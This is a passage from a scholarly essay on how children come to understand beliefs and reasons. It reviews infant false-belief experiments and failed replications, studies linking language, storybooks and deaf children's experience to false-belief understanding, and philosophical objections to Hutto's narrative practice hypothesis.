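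Another objection, from Pierre Jacob, is that one movement can serve several intentions. He and Marc Jeannerod imagined a surgeon who makes exactly the same cut whether he means to cure the patient or to enjoy the patient's pain. Gallagher would reply that people always see a movement in a setting, and bring their past dealings and habits to it. But if an observer has to combine the movement with the setting and past experience to recognise the intention, it is unclear what Gallagher means when he denies that the observer infers it. He may mean that the observer takes no separate step after perceiving. Establishing that would require evidence about the brain, and Gallagher mainly offers a different interpretation of evidence that simulation theorists also use.

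The case for direct perception is strongest for mental states that are visible in a person's face or movements, such as anger or an intention to open a door. A mistaken belief about where some chocolate is doesn't show in a facial expression. If infants respond to such beliefs, interaction theorists will find it harder to explain how.

### Experiments on infants and false beliefs

Until 2005 most psychologists thought that children began to understand false beliefs at about four. That year Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported signs of this understanding in 56 infants aged 15 months. The infants didn't have to answer any questions, because the researchers used the violation-of-expectation method, which relies on infants' tendency to look longer at events they don't expect.

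The infants watched an actor put a toy in one of two boxes. In the crucial condition, the toy moved to the other box when she couldn't see it. She then came back and reached into one of the boxes. According to *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks*, infants looked for less time when she searched where she had left the toy than when she searched where it now was. Onishi and Baillargeon concluded that the infants expected her to act on her false belief.

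Other researchers measured where children look before a person acts. In 2007 Victoria Southgate and colleagues showed 25-month-olds a film in which an actor did not see a ball being removed from the scene. Most of the children looked first towards the box where she would have expected to find it.

Some experiments let toddlers take part. Buttelmann (2014) showed 18-month-olds boxes that had pictures of blocks on them and contained blocks. An adult then reached for a box that now held a spoon instead. The toddlers could give her a spoon or a block, and their choice depended on whether she knew about the spoon or wrongly believed the box held a block.

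More recently, Woo (2022) found a positive result with younger children in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, which tested 118 toddlers aged 15 months. The toddlers saw a protagonist who wanted one of two toys, and two other characters who each opened a box. If these characters had seen the toys change places, toddlers preferred the one who opened the box containing the toy the protagonist wanted. If the characters hadn't seen the switch, toddlers preferred the one who opened the box where that toy used to be, although this didn't help the protagonist.

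### Failed replications and ManyBabies 2

Southgate's result has not replicated well. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed to reproduce it with 48 two- to three-year-olds, and failed again in a preregistered experiment with 78 children aged 25 months. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tested 160 children in two laboratories. Two of the original authors took part, and the team followed the original films and procedure as closely as they could.

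They found that only about half the children looked towards the place where the actor was about to reach, even when she knew where the ball was. This is a problem for the method, but it leaves open what the children understood. If two-year-olds don't anticipate a correct reach, their failure to anticipate a mistaken one is very little evidence about whether they understand mistakes.

The looking-time results are shaky too. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) found no sign that 18-month-olds expected people to act on false beliefs; the children seemed to have no clear prediction. However, the same researchers fully replicated a finding that two-year-olds are sensitive to other people's ignorance. By contrast, Dörrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) point out that findings from the spoken tasks for older children replicate very well, and that children who do well on one task tend to do well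 on others.

Powell's pattern suggested that toddlers might understand ignorance before false belief. They might know only that someone who saw the toy move knows where it is, and that someone who didn't see it move doesn't. *Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access* raises the same possibility for interactive tasks. It describes an experiment in which children could move a mat to show where they expected a character to go. About half (24 of 47) moved it to the box that held the object, whether the character's belief was true or false.

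ManyBabies 2, a collaboration that includes Baillargeon, Southgate and several of their critics, tested this simpler distinction first. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. The paper was still under review in 2025, but *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) includes the full manuscript.

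The participants watched a cartoon in which a bear chases a mouse. The mouse runs into an opaque tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, comes out of one of its two exits, and hides in the box at that exit. The bear follows it through the tunnel to the same box. After four such scenes, the mouse hides in one box and then moves to the other. In one version the bear sees all of this, while in the other it leaves after the mouse enters the tunnel and returns only when the mouse is in the second box. The bear then enters the tunnel and the picture freezes for four seconds, while an eye-tracker or a webcam records which exit the viewer looks at.

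Someone who keeps track of what the bear knows should look more at the exit near the mouse when the bear has seen where the mouse went. Adults did this. By the manuscript's statistical estimates, they spent about 58% of their looking time on that exit when the bear knew where the mouse was and 38% when it didn't. Toddlers did the opposite, spending about 56% of their looking time there when the bear knew and 66% when it didn't.

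Nobody had predicted this result, and the researchers call it puzzling. The toddlers probably followed the chase, because they were still anticipating the bear's exit at better than chance just before the test scene. But the test scene was complicated for a two-year-old, because the mouse hides twice and the bear comes and goes. The bear also stayed away longer in the ignorance version. The researchers chose this scene so that they could later adapt it to test false beliefs, and they acknowledge that simpler versions are possible. They leave open whether toddlers lack the distinction or just didn't show it here.

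The ManyBabies 2 result conflicts with the explanation that Powell's findings suggested. If toddlers fail false-belief tasks but reliably distinguish knowledge from ignorance, they should have passed this task. The result doesn't refute Onishi and Baillargeon, because ManyBabies 2 used a different method and did not test false beliefs.

### Three readings of the infant findings

Nativists think that the ability to attribute beliefs is present from infancy. Kaltefleiter (2022) calls this the conceptual continuity view, because it implies that children don't gain a new concept at four. On this view, three-year-olds answer wrongly about Maxi because the task makes other demands, such as understanding the question and holding back the first answer that comes to mind. Infants seemed to take account of false beliefs in how long they looked, whom they preferred and what they handed over, and the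 variety of these results supports the nativist view. The failed replications weaken that support, although a nativist can blame at least some of them on poor methods.

Heyes, in *False belief in infancy*, reviews more than 20 of the positive experiments and argues that the infants needn't have understood anything about minds. She thinks they look longer at whatever is perceptually new to them. If an infant has mostly seen a hand go to a green box, for example, a hand going to a yellow one is a new combination of movement and colour. This kind of novelty can't fully explain the results, because in Onishi and Baillargeon's experiment infants looked for longer or shorter times at the same reach depending on what the actor had seen. Heyes therefore also appeals to general processes, such as attention and memory, which could affect what an infant retains from the earlier scenes. Her account explains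 looking times better than it explains helping, where a toddler has to decide what to give somebody.

Other people may also influence infants' memories. *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory* (2025) reports evidence from pupil size that nine-month-olds make "altercentric" errors, misremembering an object's location in a way that leans towards another person's view of the scene. By 18 months, infants remembered the true location equally well whatever the other person believed. A baby who makes this error might seem to be tracking another person's false belief when she has only misremembered the location herself.

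Gallagher gives the enactivist reading in a footnote. He suggests that Onishi and Baillargeon's infants saw what the actor intended to do in a setting that included who had seen what, and noticed when she did something else, without needing to think about a belief hidden in her mind. But an infant who expects people to act on what they last saw, even after the facts have changed, is doing most of what a nativist means by tracking a belief. Gallagher's description assumes less, but he doesn't say what the infant would do differently if the nativist were right.

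Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) offer the enactivist a more definite proposal, in which children come to understand beliefs in two steps. Toddlers first respond practically to a misinformed person in front of them, by helping or correcting her. At preschool age, they can also stand back, judge that her view is wrong, and predict what she will do. This proposal fits the helping experiments and children's late success with Maxi. It also implies that researchers should find early understanding more easily when toddlers take part than when they watch a film, which ManyBabies 2 could not test.

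### What early belief-tracking would mean for Hutto

If 15-month-olds do attribute false beliefs, as nativists claim, Hutto would have to give up his view that children acquire the concept of belief through language. The narrative practice hypothesis could survive, because it concerns reasons and not belief alone.

However, this defence is weaker than it looks. Woo's toddlers apparently did more than attribute a belief. To prefer the character who opened the wrong box, they had to connect her goal with her mistaken belief. Hutto says children learn to make a very similar connection from stories.

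He could reply that a child can like a character without understanding her reason, much less being able to give it. That seems fair, since no toddler in these experiments had to say why someone acted or consider a different explanation. But then stories would be teaching children to express and refine a pattern they already used, rather than introducing them to it, and many theory theorists could accept that.

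If the infant findings instead prove unreliable, Fodor loses some of his best evidence, and Hutto can keep his claim that the concept of belief comes with language. Another of Zimmer's studies gives some support to Hutto's timetable. Where 27-month-olds looked showed that they already distinguished "know" from "think" and spontaneously favoured the speaker who said "know", at an age when many children are starting to join in conversations. But unreliable infant findings would fit Alison Gopnik's version of theory theory equally well, since it also holds that children learn about belief during these years.

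## What is the evidence that stories and talk about minds drive children's grasp of reasons?

If children learn about belief between ages two and five, as both Hutto and Gopnik think, children who hear more about minds in those years should understand them sooner. Most psychologists have tested this by comparing children who happen to differ in language skills or in how their parents talk. Such comparisons are weak evidence about causes, because talkative families differ from quiet ones in many other ways. Studies of deaf children provide better evidence, since a deaf child's early access to sign language depends largely on whether the parents are deaf too. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers randomly choose which children get extra stories or conversation.

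Nearly all of these researchers tested children's understanding of false belief, which Hutto regards as only one part of understanding reasons. Even a reliable result can therefore be weak evidence for or against his hypothesis.

### Language skills, parents' talk and books at home

In 2007 Karen Milligan, Janet Astington and Lisa Ain Dack pooled 104 studies of nearly 9,000 children under seven. Children with better language skills tended to do better on false-belief tasks, with a correlation of 0.43. Language accounted for about 18% of the variation in false-belief scores, or about 10% after allowing for age.

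Some language tests predict false-belief scores much better than others. De Villiers and de Villiers (2025), in *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, list the shares from the meta-analysis, and the correlations follow from them:

| Language test | Share of variation in false-belief scores | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for that-clauses | 44% | 0.66 |
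| Syntax | 29% | 0.54 |
| General language | 27% | 0.52 |
| Semantics | 23% | 0.48 |
| Receptive vocabulary | 12% | 0.35 |

In the test at the top of the table, an experimenter tells the child that a woman said there was a bug in her cereal, shows that it was only a raisin, and asks what the woman said was there. Three-year-olds tend to answer "a raisin", although they have just heard the right answer. Fewer studies used this test than the others. It also resembles a false-belief task, because children have to report a claim they know is false, and this similarity may explain part of the high correlation.

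Jill de Villiers thinks that-clauses matter because they let a true sentence contain a false one. "Miriam said that she baked the bread" can be true even if Miriam bought it. A child who has mastered this construction has a way of representing somebody else's mistake. Three-year-olds have trouble with such sentences, but not with "Anna told him to play in the garden", where "to play in the garden" is neither true nor false. In English, "want" takes the same kind of phrase, which may be one reason children talk about desires earlier than beliefs.

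Studies that follow the same children over time can suggest whether they first understand false beliefs or that-clauses. De Villiers and Jennie Pyers tracked 28 preschoolers for a year, expecting that they would need to understand false beliefs first. They found the opposite order. In 2021, however, Ditte Boeg Thomsen and colleagues found that each ability influenced the other among 45 children.

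The much larger 2025 study by de Villiers and de Villiers tested 258 children, most of them from low-income families in Texas and Florida, at the start and end of a preschool year. Their average false-belief score rose from 5.9 to 9.0 out of 14. Vocabulary and that-clause comprehension at the start both predicted false-belief scores at the end, after allowing for earlier false-belief scores and inhibitory control (the ability to hold back a first response). The language tests added 7% to the variation explained.

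In a fuller statistical model, early skill with that-clauses had no direct effect on later false-belief scores. The important link was between skill with that-clauses and false-belief scores when the researchers measured both at the end of the year, so it can't show which came first.

Ted Ruffman, Lance Slade and Elena Crowe (2002) asked 82 mothers to describe pictures to their children at three points over a year. The children of mothers who talked more about mental states later did better on theory-of-mind tests, even after allowing for the children's earlier scores, language and age, and the mothers' education. Children's early scores did not predict how their mothers talked later. This suggests that the talk influenced the children rather than the reverse, although the genes mothers and children share could also contribute to the link.

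Mothers seem to adjust what they say to their children's age. For *Mothers' Mental State Talk and 3- to 5-Year-Old Children's Theory of Mind*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) recorded Chinese mothers reading with their children. Mothers of older children talked less about desires and more about thinking and knowing. The researchers saw each family only once, so they could not tell who was influencing whom.

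The link is weak, whatever its direction. *Family Correlates of False Belief Understanding in Early Childhood*, a meta-analysis of 93 studies, reports a correlation of about 0.2 between parents' mental-state talk and children's false-belief scores, or 4% of the variation. The association remains after allowing for verbal ability. In a study of 91 Australian children that de Villiers and de Villiers describe, mothers' talk about minds predicted children's false-belief scores only through the children's own mastery of that-clauses. If that is right, such talk helps by teaching grammar, and other talk with the same grammar might help just as much.

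A study by Raymond Mar, Jennifer Tackett and Chris Moore (2010) is closer to Hutto's interest in stories. To estimate how many storybooks 55 children aged four to six knew, they asked parents to pick out real children's titles and authors from a list that also contained invented ones. Children whose parents recognised more did better on theory-of-mind tests, even after allowing for age, sex, vocabulary and family income. The same was true of children's films but not of television.

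The result for films is interesting because a child can watch a film without an adult reading to her. But parents who know many children's films may also talk about them with their children. Television programmes tell stories too, and the study can't explain why films would help when television doesn't.

### Deaf children and a new sign language

Most deaf children have hearing parents, many of whom never learn to sign fluently. Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal (1995) gave a simple false-belief task to 26 deaf children aged 8 to 13 who used sign language at school. About two-thirds failed the task, which most hearing children pass by age five. Peterson and Siegal later found that deaf children with fluent signers at home did about as well as hearing children, so deafness itself was not the cause.

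Peterson and Siegal blamed a lack of conversation, since children who can't talk easily with their families miss years of remarks about what people think. These children also miss out on bedtime stories, vocabulary and grammar, so the comparison can't show which of these losses matters.

A sceptic might say that the deaf children understood belief but not the question. In *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task*, Westra (2016) offers a subtler version of this objection on behalf of nativists. He argues that social and linguistic experience affects when children pass the task because it helps them work out what the experimenter is asking.

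Researchers have tried to avoid this problem with tests that need very little language. In one, the child sees a picture of a boy fishing, with his rod bending and a flap covering the end of the line. She lifts the flap and finds a boot, which the boy can't see. Then she chooses a picture to put in the boy's empty thought bubble: a fish, a boot or a bird. De Villiers and de Villiers report that deaf children with delayed language lag on tests like this too, although in one study they matched hearing children on inhibitory control and related skills. This makes Westra's account less plausible for these children, but the test still involves a question, which the adult asks by pointing at the empty thought bubble.

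Oddly, the same deaf children were as good as hearing children at deception games. They may have learned how to mislead an opponent without being able to represent what the opponent then believed.

The most striking evidence comes from Nicaragua, where deaf children who met at new special schools from the late 1970s created a sign language. The first generation's version had few signs for mental states. Children who arrived later enriched the language, and were often more fluent than the older signers. Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) gave members of both generations a false-belief test that used pictures and required little language. The older signers, who were adults, mostly failed, while the younger ones mostly passed. Two years later, some of the older signers had learned more signs for thinking and knowing, and their false-belief scores had improved.

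The study included fewer than 20 people. But the adults who failed had lived among other people for over two decades, so the result is good evidence that ordinary social life without a rich language isn't enough for someone to pass this kind of test. It supports Hutto's view that the concept of belief depends on language. It doesn't show that stories in particular matter, because the first generation lacked the signs, sentence structures and conversations that might have taught them about belief, as well as any stories that depended on these.

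Children who can hear but have language impairments provide a partial test of whether exposure to stories and conversation is enough, since they usually grow up with both. Kristine Kahr Nilsson and Kristine Jensen de López pooled 17 studies with 745 children aged 4 to 12. Aalborg University's *Children with language impairment have more difficulties understanding Theory of Mind* (2016) reports that those with impairments scored almost one standard deviation (0.98) below other children of the same age on theory of mind. Exposure to stories does not seem to be enough if a child has difficulty following the language used in them.

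### Stories and minds in other cultures

Folk psychology should vary with the stories people tell if they learn it from stories. Angeline Lillard's 1998 review collected evidence that people in many societies explain behaviour by situations and social roles more often than Americans do, and that some rarely discuss other people's thoughts. This fits Hutto's hypothesis, but what people choose to talk about may differ from what they understand.

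Penelope Vinden (1996) tested Quechua-speaking children aged four to eight in Peru, whose language has few separate words for mental states. The children could distinguish how an object looked from what it really was, but did poorly on questions about false beliefs. But when Tara Callaghan and colleagues (2005) gave a simpler task to 267 children in Canada, India, Peru, Samoa and Thailand, most children in each country passed by about age five. Some of Vinden's results may therefore reflect how she asked the questions.

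Ameneh Shahaeian and colleagues (2011) gave five tasks on understanding minds to 77 Australian and 58 Iranian children aged three to six. The two groups did equally well overall, but Iranian children understood that people can lack knowledge before they understood that opinions differ, and Australian children learned these in reverse. Researchers had already found the Iranian order among children in China. Shahaeian and colleagues linked it to an upbringing that values knowledge and avoids open disagreement.

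In *Narratives, culture, and folk psychology*, Anika Fiebich considers what such findings mean for Hutto's account. She distinguishes stories that mention mental states, which she says are more common in the West, from stories that describe what a person does in a particular social setting. She concludes that children have to learn mental-state terms to pass false-belief tasks, and for these tasks she favours theory theory over Hutto's account.

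Her distinction suggests a better test of his hypothesis than comparing the ages at which children pass false-belief tasks. If children mostly hear stories about behaviour and settings, they should learn to explain actions in those terms and be slower to mention beliefs and desires, even when they do well on false-belief tasks. The studies by Vinden, Callaghan and Shahaeian were not designed to test this.

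Similar questions arise when schooling differs within one country. In *Literacy predicts performance on a second-order false-belief task*, Gedik, De la Garza and Dabrowska (2026) tested two groups of Turkish women, 41 who could read little or nothing and 35 who were literate. The women listened to two illustrated stories and answered questions about what one character thought another believed. By the usual scoring method, the literate women got 81% right and the others about 20%. When asked why a character thought as she did, the literate women answered correctly 78% of the time and the others 18%.

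The study by Gedik and colleagues probably reveals more about schooling and tests than about stories. Women who can't read have still heard stories, since every culture has storytelling, as the researchers point out. Taken at face value, then, the result would mean that spoken stories don't teach people to handle beliefs about beliefs. But the women who couldn't read also did badly on a simple question about the facts of the story, such as where the chocolate was now, answering correctly only 46% of the time. The researchers suspect that the pictures may have confused them. The literate women also averaged 17 years of schooling, compared with less than one year for the others.

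### Training children with that-clauses and conversation

Experiments can separate these influences because researchers control what each group hears. In an early experiment, Slaughter and Gopnik (1996), *Conceptual coherence in the child's theory of mind*, one group of children got practice and feedback on questions about beliefs, and another on questions about desires and perception. Both groups then did better on false-belief tasks than children who had practised number problems. Gopnik's theory predicts this, because she thinks children revise connected ideas when they get new evidence. The training used no storybooks, so the result also shows that children can improve on these tasks without hearing a story.

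In *The role of language in the development of false belief understanding*, Lohmann and Tomasello (2003) tested which kind of talk helps by training 138 German-speaking children, mostly three-year-olds, over three sessions. Some children handled misleading objects, such as a pen that looked like a flower, while an adult talked with them about what the objects seemed to be and really were. Others heard that-clauses but saw no misleading objects. Both groups improved, and children who got both kinds of training improved most. Children who saw the objects with hardly any talk did not improve.

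In the same year, Courtney Hale and Helen Tager-Flusberg trained 60 children aged three and four who had failed false-belief tasks. Practice with that-clauses raised their false-belief scores about as much as direct training on false belief did. Practice with relative clauses, as in "the boy who had red hair", did not raise those scores.

Flaws in both experiments weaken their apparent support for de Villiers. Boeg Thomsen, Kandemirci and colleagues, in *Do complement clauses with first- or third-person perspective support false-belief reasoning?*, point out that both used that-clauses in their false-belief tests, so training may only have helped children understand the test questions. Lohmann and Tomasello's discussion group also seems to have heard the phrase "Let's hear what he says" 16 times, which contains the kind of clause that group's training was supposed to avoid. Hale and Tager-Flusberg's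 training, by contrast, included only two genuine that-clauses, because the rest of the reported speech was direct quotation.

Boeg Thomsen and colleagues ran a more careful experiment with 76 English three-year-olds. Over several weeks, all the children handled soap shaped like a banana, guessed at animals seen through holes in a book, and watched a doll look for lost objects. The groups differed only in how the experimenter described what a puppet or doll thought. One group heard simple sentences ("That's a tiger"), another heard "I think that that's a tiger", and a third heard "He thinks that that's a tiger". The false-belief tests contained no that-clauses.

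Children in the "I think" group improved significantly more than those who heard simple sentences. Children in the "he thinks" group did not improve significantly more than the simple-sentence group, but they also did not differ significantly from the "I think" group. The estimated advantage of "I think" was about a third of a point per question for a child who knew almost nothing about that-clauses at the start, and it was smaller for children who knew more. If the researchers used raw pretest scores in the calculation, as they appear to have done, the advantage was close to zero for a child with an average pretest score. They had not registered their analysis in advance, and the final model included only 64 children. The experiment suggests that hearing that-clauses can help beginners, but other researchers need to repeat it.

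The study also bears on Hutto's hypothesis in a way its designers didn't intend. All three groups watched short scenes in which a character made a mistake, discovered the truth and corrected himself. If these scenes count as simple stories, children benefited differently from the same stories depending on how an adult worded the characters' thoughts.

### Training children with storybooks

Nicole Guajardo and Anne Watson (2002) read storybooks with three- and four-year-olds and discussed the characters' thoughts with them. In their second study, which trained children one at a time, the trained children improved more on theory-of-mind tasks than untrained children did. This is the kind of activity Hutto has in mind, but the children got stories and discussion together, so either could have caused the improvement.

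Joan Peskin and Astington (2004) tested whether mental words in the text make a difference. Teachers, parents and researchers read about 70 picture books to 48 kindergarten children over four weeks. For one group, the researchers had rewritten the text to include many words such as "think", "know" and "guess". The other group heard the same books without these words. Peskin and Astington expected the extra words to help.

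In a study by Peskin and Astington, two groups of children heard the same picture-book stories, but only one group's versions had added words such as "think" and "know". Children in that group used more of these words when telling stories, but did not understand them better. The other group improved more at explaining the actions of someone with a false belief. Peskin and Astington suggested that children learn more when they have to work out a character's thoughts from the pictures and the plot.

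This is one of the few results about explaining actions rather than predicting them. It helps Hutto's case by weakening Tollefsen's complaint that children's books rarely mention reasons, because books that leave thoughts unstated may teach children more. But adding more mental verbs made the belief-desire pattern easier to find and did not help, which also counts against the idea that children pick up the pattern from these verbs on the page, as a simple pattern learner would.

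*The effects of bookreading with and without mental state themes* reports an experiment that varied the plot instead. The researchers assigned 67 low-income children aged four and five to a control group or one of two reading groups. One reading group heard books in which characters had false beliefs or deceived each other, and the other heard books without such themes. Interactive reading improved the children's theory-of-mind abilities, and the books with mental-state themes helped more with active deception than the other books did. The researchers recommend further studies to separate the effects of mental-state themes, concepts and words.

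In an experiment in Italy, 70 three- and four-year-olds listened to stories full of words about mental states for two months. After the stories, half of them played language games and had conversations that encouraged them to use these words. Four-year-olds in this group improved more on false belief than the other children their age, and three-year-olds improved more at understanding emotions. Since all the children heard the stories, the difference must have come from what happened afterwards. But the other children had no special language activity, so extra attention from an adult may also have helped.

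Experiments with school-age children deal with this problem better. *Mentalization-based interventions in schools for enhancing socio-emotional competencies and positive behaviour*, a systematic review, describes a trial in which 91 children aged nine and ten took part in four 50-minute sessions. The group that discussed mental states, using stories and exercises on mental verbs, improved more on advanced theory-of-mind tasks than the group that discussed physical events. In a similar programme with 72 children aged eight and nine, the advantage was 0.79 standard deviations, and the trained children were still ahead two months later. So talk about minds has an effect beyond that of conversation in general, at least for children who can already explain many actions by reasons.

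The largest randomised comparison comes from the children in de Villiers and de Villiers's study. They belonged to a bigger trial that randomly assigned 110 preschools to a new curriculum or their usual teaching. At the end of the year, children taught the new curriculum averaged 9.25 out of 14 on false belief, compared with 7.63 for the others, a difference of roughly half a standard deviation. But the curriculum combined books with literacy and maths lessons, and in some schools with lessons about emotions. Only 43 of the 258 children were in the comparison group, and the analysis excluded children who had not completed all the relevant tests.

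In 2016 Stefan Hofmann and colleagues pooled 45 controlled experiments on training theory of mind, with 1,529 children, and found an average effect of 0.75 standard deviations. This is much larger than the correlations with family talk would suggest, perhaps partly because many programmes trained children on tasks resembling the tests.

Recent storybook research now mostly measures outcomes other than children's grasp of reasons. Schapira and Grazzani (2025), in *Shared book reading and promoting social and emotional competences in educational settings*, reviewed 15 programmes in nurseries and preschools, with between 10 and 205 children each. Nearly all measured how well children understood emotions or how kindly they behaved. Muhinyi, Stewart and Rowland (2025), in *Encouraging use of complex language in preschoolers*, randomly assigned children to simple or complex stories. This could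 have been a good test of Hutto's hypothesis, but they measured the children's language. *Picture book reading improves children's learning understanding* reports that eight weeks of reading and discussion had a medium-sized effect on children's understanding of what teaching and learning are.

Some smaller trials still measure theory of mind. Grazzani (2024), in *Promoting theory of mind and emotion understanding in preschool settings*, divided 34 children equally into two groups. The control group drew or played, while the other group heard or watched stories and then talked about the characters' thoughts and feelings. This design can test whether the combination works, but it can't separate the effect of the stories from that of the talk.

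### Adults who read fiction

If stories teach people about reasons, reading more of them might also help adults. In 2013 David Kidd and Emanuele Castano reported five experiments in which people who had just read a short piece of literary fiction did better on tests such as judging emotions from photographs of eyes. Maria Eugenia Panero and colleagues failed to reproduce the effect in 2016 with 792 people, and a large replication project also failed to reproduce it in 2018. That year David Dodell-Feder and Diana Tamir pooled 14 experiments and found a small average benefit of about 0.15 standard deviations.

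People who have read a lot of fiction over their lives also tend to score higher, but this may be because socially skilled people enjoy novels more. Recognising an emotion from someone's eyes is also very different from explaining why someone left a party. Hutto's hypothesis is about how children first learn to give reasons, so it could be true even if reading a few pages of literary fiction had no effect on adults.

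### An experiment on reasons

There is good evidence that language helps children understand false belief. It comes from studies of deaf children and Nicaraguan adults and from several experiments, and the flaws in one kind of study are mostly absent from the others. There is much less evidence about children's grasp of reasons. Researchers have rarely asked children to say why somebody acted, except in Peskin and Astington's explanation task and some of the tests for older children. Very few experiments have varied stories while keeping conversation and grammar the same.

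A better experiment would start with four- and five-year-olds who already pass false-belief tasks and understand that-clauses. On Hutto's account, these children know what beliefs and desires are but still have to learn how they combine. Half would hear stories about people who act for reasons. The other half would hear unconnected facts about the same characters, with the same mental verbs and that-clauses, such as "Anna thinks that the shop is shut" and "Tom wants a kite." An adult would also talk with some children in each half about why people at their nursery had done various things, and with the others, for just as long, about objects and places.

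Afterwards, the experimenter would show every child new characters doing puzzling things and ask why they did them. A good answer would name a belief and a desire that fit together. The experimenter would then add a fact about the character, such as that she never minds being teased, and see whether the child changed her explanation. This would test the sensitivity to particular people that Hutto thinks stories provide. Scorers shouldn't know which group a child was in. Researchers would need about 100 children per group to reliably detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between any two groups.

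All four groups would get the same grammar, so that-clauses couldn't explain any differences between them. If the children who heard stories gave better explanations, whatever the adult talked about, Hutto would have the evidence he lacks. If talking about real people's reasons worked just as well without stories, Gopnik could say that children need evidence about minds and can get it anywhere. Hutto might reply that these conversations count as folk psychological narratives under his broad definition, so he would need to say before the experiment which groups he counted as having heard one.

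## Can stories teach what a child needs in order to understand stories?

The children in this experiment would understand a good deal about minds before they heard any of the stories. Some critics think that is unavoidable. If a child can't follow a story about people's reasons until she understands reasons, she can't have learned about reasons from stories in the first place. The objection runs as follows:

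1. A child learns something from a story only if she can follow it.
2. To follow a story about people who act for reasons, she must already understand reasons.
3. Nobody can learn for the first time something they already understand.
4. So children do not first learn to understand reasons from stories.

Few people would dispute steps 1 and 3. Step 2 is the controversial one, and critics have several ways of arguing for it or for something close to it:

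- Following a story takes mindreading, the psychologists' word for working out what other people think, want and intend.
- Learning from anyone who speaks takes an ability to recognise what the speaker intends.
- No teaching could give a creature its first ability to think about thoughts.
- The first storytellers must have understood reasons before there were any stories to learn from.

### Following "Little Red Riding Hood"

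In *Why reading minds is not like reading words*, Strickland and Jacob mainly respond to Cecilia Heyes and Chris Frith, who argued in 2014 that adults teach children to read minds much as they teach them to read print. They also reject Gallagher and Hutto's view in a single sentence, because they think that understanding and enjoying a story like "Little Red Riding Hood" clearly requires mindreading.

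Hutto can agree with this, because he assumes that children already have a practical grasp of belief and desire, and uses stories to explain only how the two combine. So the objection works against him only if following a story also requires understanding how belief and desire combine.

Pierre Jacob himself makes a similar distinction in the discussion below the essay. He says that the ability to attribute mental states may not be enough to explain an action. To answer a why-question, a person has to set aside many irrelevant alternatives and treat the action as the conclusion of reasoning from what the agent wants and believes. Jacob doesn't think children learn this from stories, but his distinction leaves them something to learn after they understand belief.

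We can test Hutto's reply by imagining three children listening to "Little Red Riding Hood". The first understands only goals and emotions. She can follow most of the plot: the grandmother is ill, the girl wants to cheer her up, the wolf wants to eat the girl, and the girl is frightened and runs. She will get lost when the girl walks up to the bed, because as far as the child can tell, the girl is walking up to a wolf. She may decide that the girl is brave, or just wait for the chase.

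The second child also understands belief, so she knows that the girl thinks the wolf is her grandmother. According to Hutto, she may still be unable to explain why the girl goes up to the bed. The third child can explain it by combining the girl's mistake with her wish to comfort her grandmother. She can also say, for example, that the girl would have run away at once if she had recognised the wolf.

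The first child shows that following a story is a matter of degree. The false-belief task, which is itself a short story, provides some evidence for this. Most 4- to 6-year-olds who answered wrongly about Maxi had followed the events but had not understood that he was mistaken.

Jacob might deny that the first child is possible. He points out that people usually can't tell what someone wants from her actions without assuming something about her beliefs. A woman who reaches into a box is reaching for her toy only if she thinks the toy is in there. But a young child could manage without considering beliefs if she expected everyone to act on the facts as she knows them. This would work until a character made a mistake, which is when the first child gets confused.

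The second child is more of a problem for Hutto. It is hard to see how she could enjoy the scene at the bed if she had no idea that the girl's mistake explained what the girl was doing. So the child probably already understands some of the connection between belief, desire and action.

Hutto's best answer is that a child can understand "thinks" in one scene, perhaps because her mother has just said "She thinks it's Granny, so she's going to give her the treats", but can't yet use it to explain what a new character does. He says that children at story time rely on a limited mastery of mental words, and that adults' questions push them to extend it. This isn't circular, since people learn new words from sentences in much the same way, by understanding most of the sentence first.

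### Learning from a speaker

Strickland and Jacob also have a broader argument, which applies to conversation as well as stories. Jacob sets it out in three steps:

1. Learning to read words rests on cultural learning.
2. Cultural learning rests on mindreading.
3. So mindreading cannot rest on cultural learning.

The conclusion follows from the second step alone, which Strickland and Jacob base on the work of Paul Grice, and of Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, on how people communicate. On their view, a listener learns from a speaker only by recognising that the speaker intends to tell him something relevant. When a father points at a picture and says "wolf", his daughter has to realise that he means to show her something. Strickland and Jacob add that infants respond selectively to direct eye contact, baby talk and people who react to what the infants do.

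Restricting the hypothesis to how beliefs and desires combine does not help Hutto here. He thinks children get the concept of belief from conversation, which would be impossible if learning from conversation already required that concept.

Heyes rejects the second step. She has spent much of her career studying social learning in which nobody intends to teach and the learner doesn't think anyone does. Young rats, for instance, come to prefer foods they have smelled on another rat's breath. She is therefore "more optimistic" that children can learn from teaching, and even learn language, before they can read minds. She calls her view a bootstrapping story and admits that from a distance this "looks an awful lot like circularity". But learning a language is very different from learning what is good to eat, and Heyes doesn't claim to have settled whether mindreading or language comes first.

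The dispute depends on how much the listener has to recognise. On Grice's full analysis, a speaker intends the listener to believe something partly because the listener recognises that intention. A child who had to grasp all that would need the concept of belief before she could learn anything from speech. But she may only need to see that her father wants her to look at the picture, which interaction theorists think children can do from about their first birthday. She could then learn from him without already understanding belief, let alone reasons. The evidence about eye contact and baby talk fits this simpler account at least as well as it fits Grice's.

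Jurgens (2020), in *New Developments in Enactive Social Cognition*, lists several writers, including Hutto, who deny that understanding communication depends on recognising the speaker's communicative intention. Language models may also be a counterexample, since they learn from text without first interacting with people.

### Thinking about thoughts for the first time

Sperber raises a more fundamental objection in a comment on Strickland and Jacob's essay. He says he has never seen an account of how a creature could learn to metarepresent, that is, to represent a representation as such. He imagines a species that has no notion of representations. Its members can represent that the cat is on the mat, but not that Leila believes it is. Sperber thinks that teaching them to metarepresent would be almost as hopeless as teaching an animal that sees in black and white to see colours. Children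 who learn to read don't face this problem, because they can already tell shapes apart.

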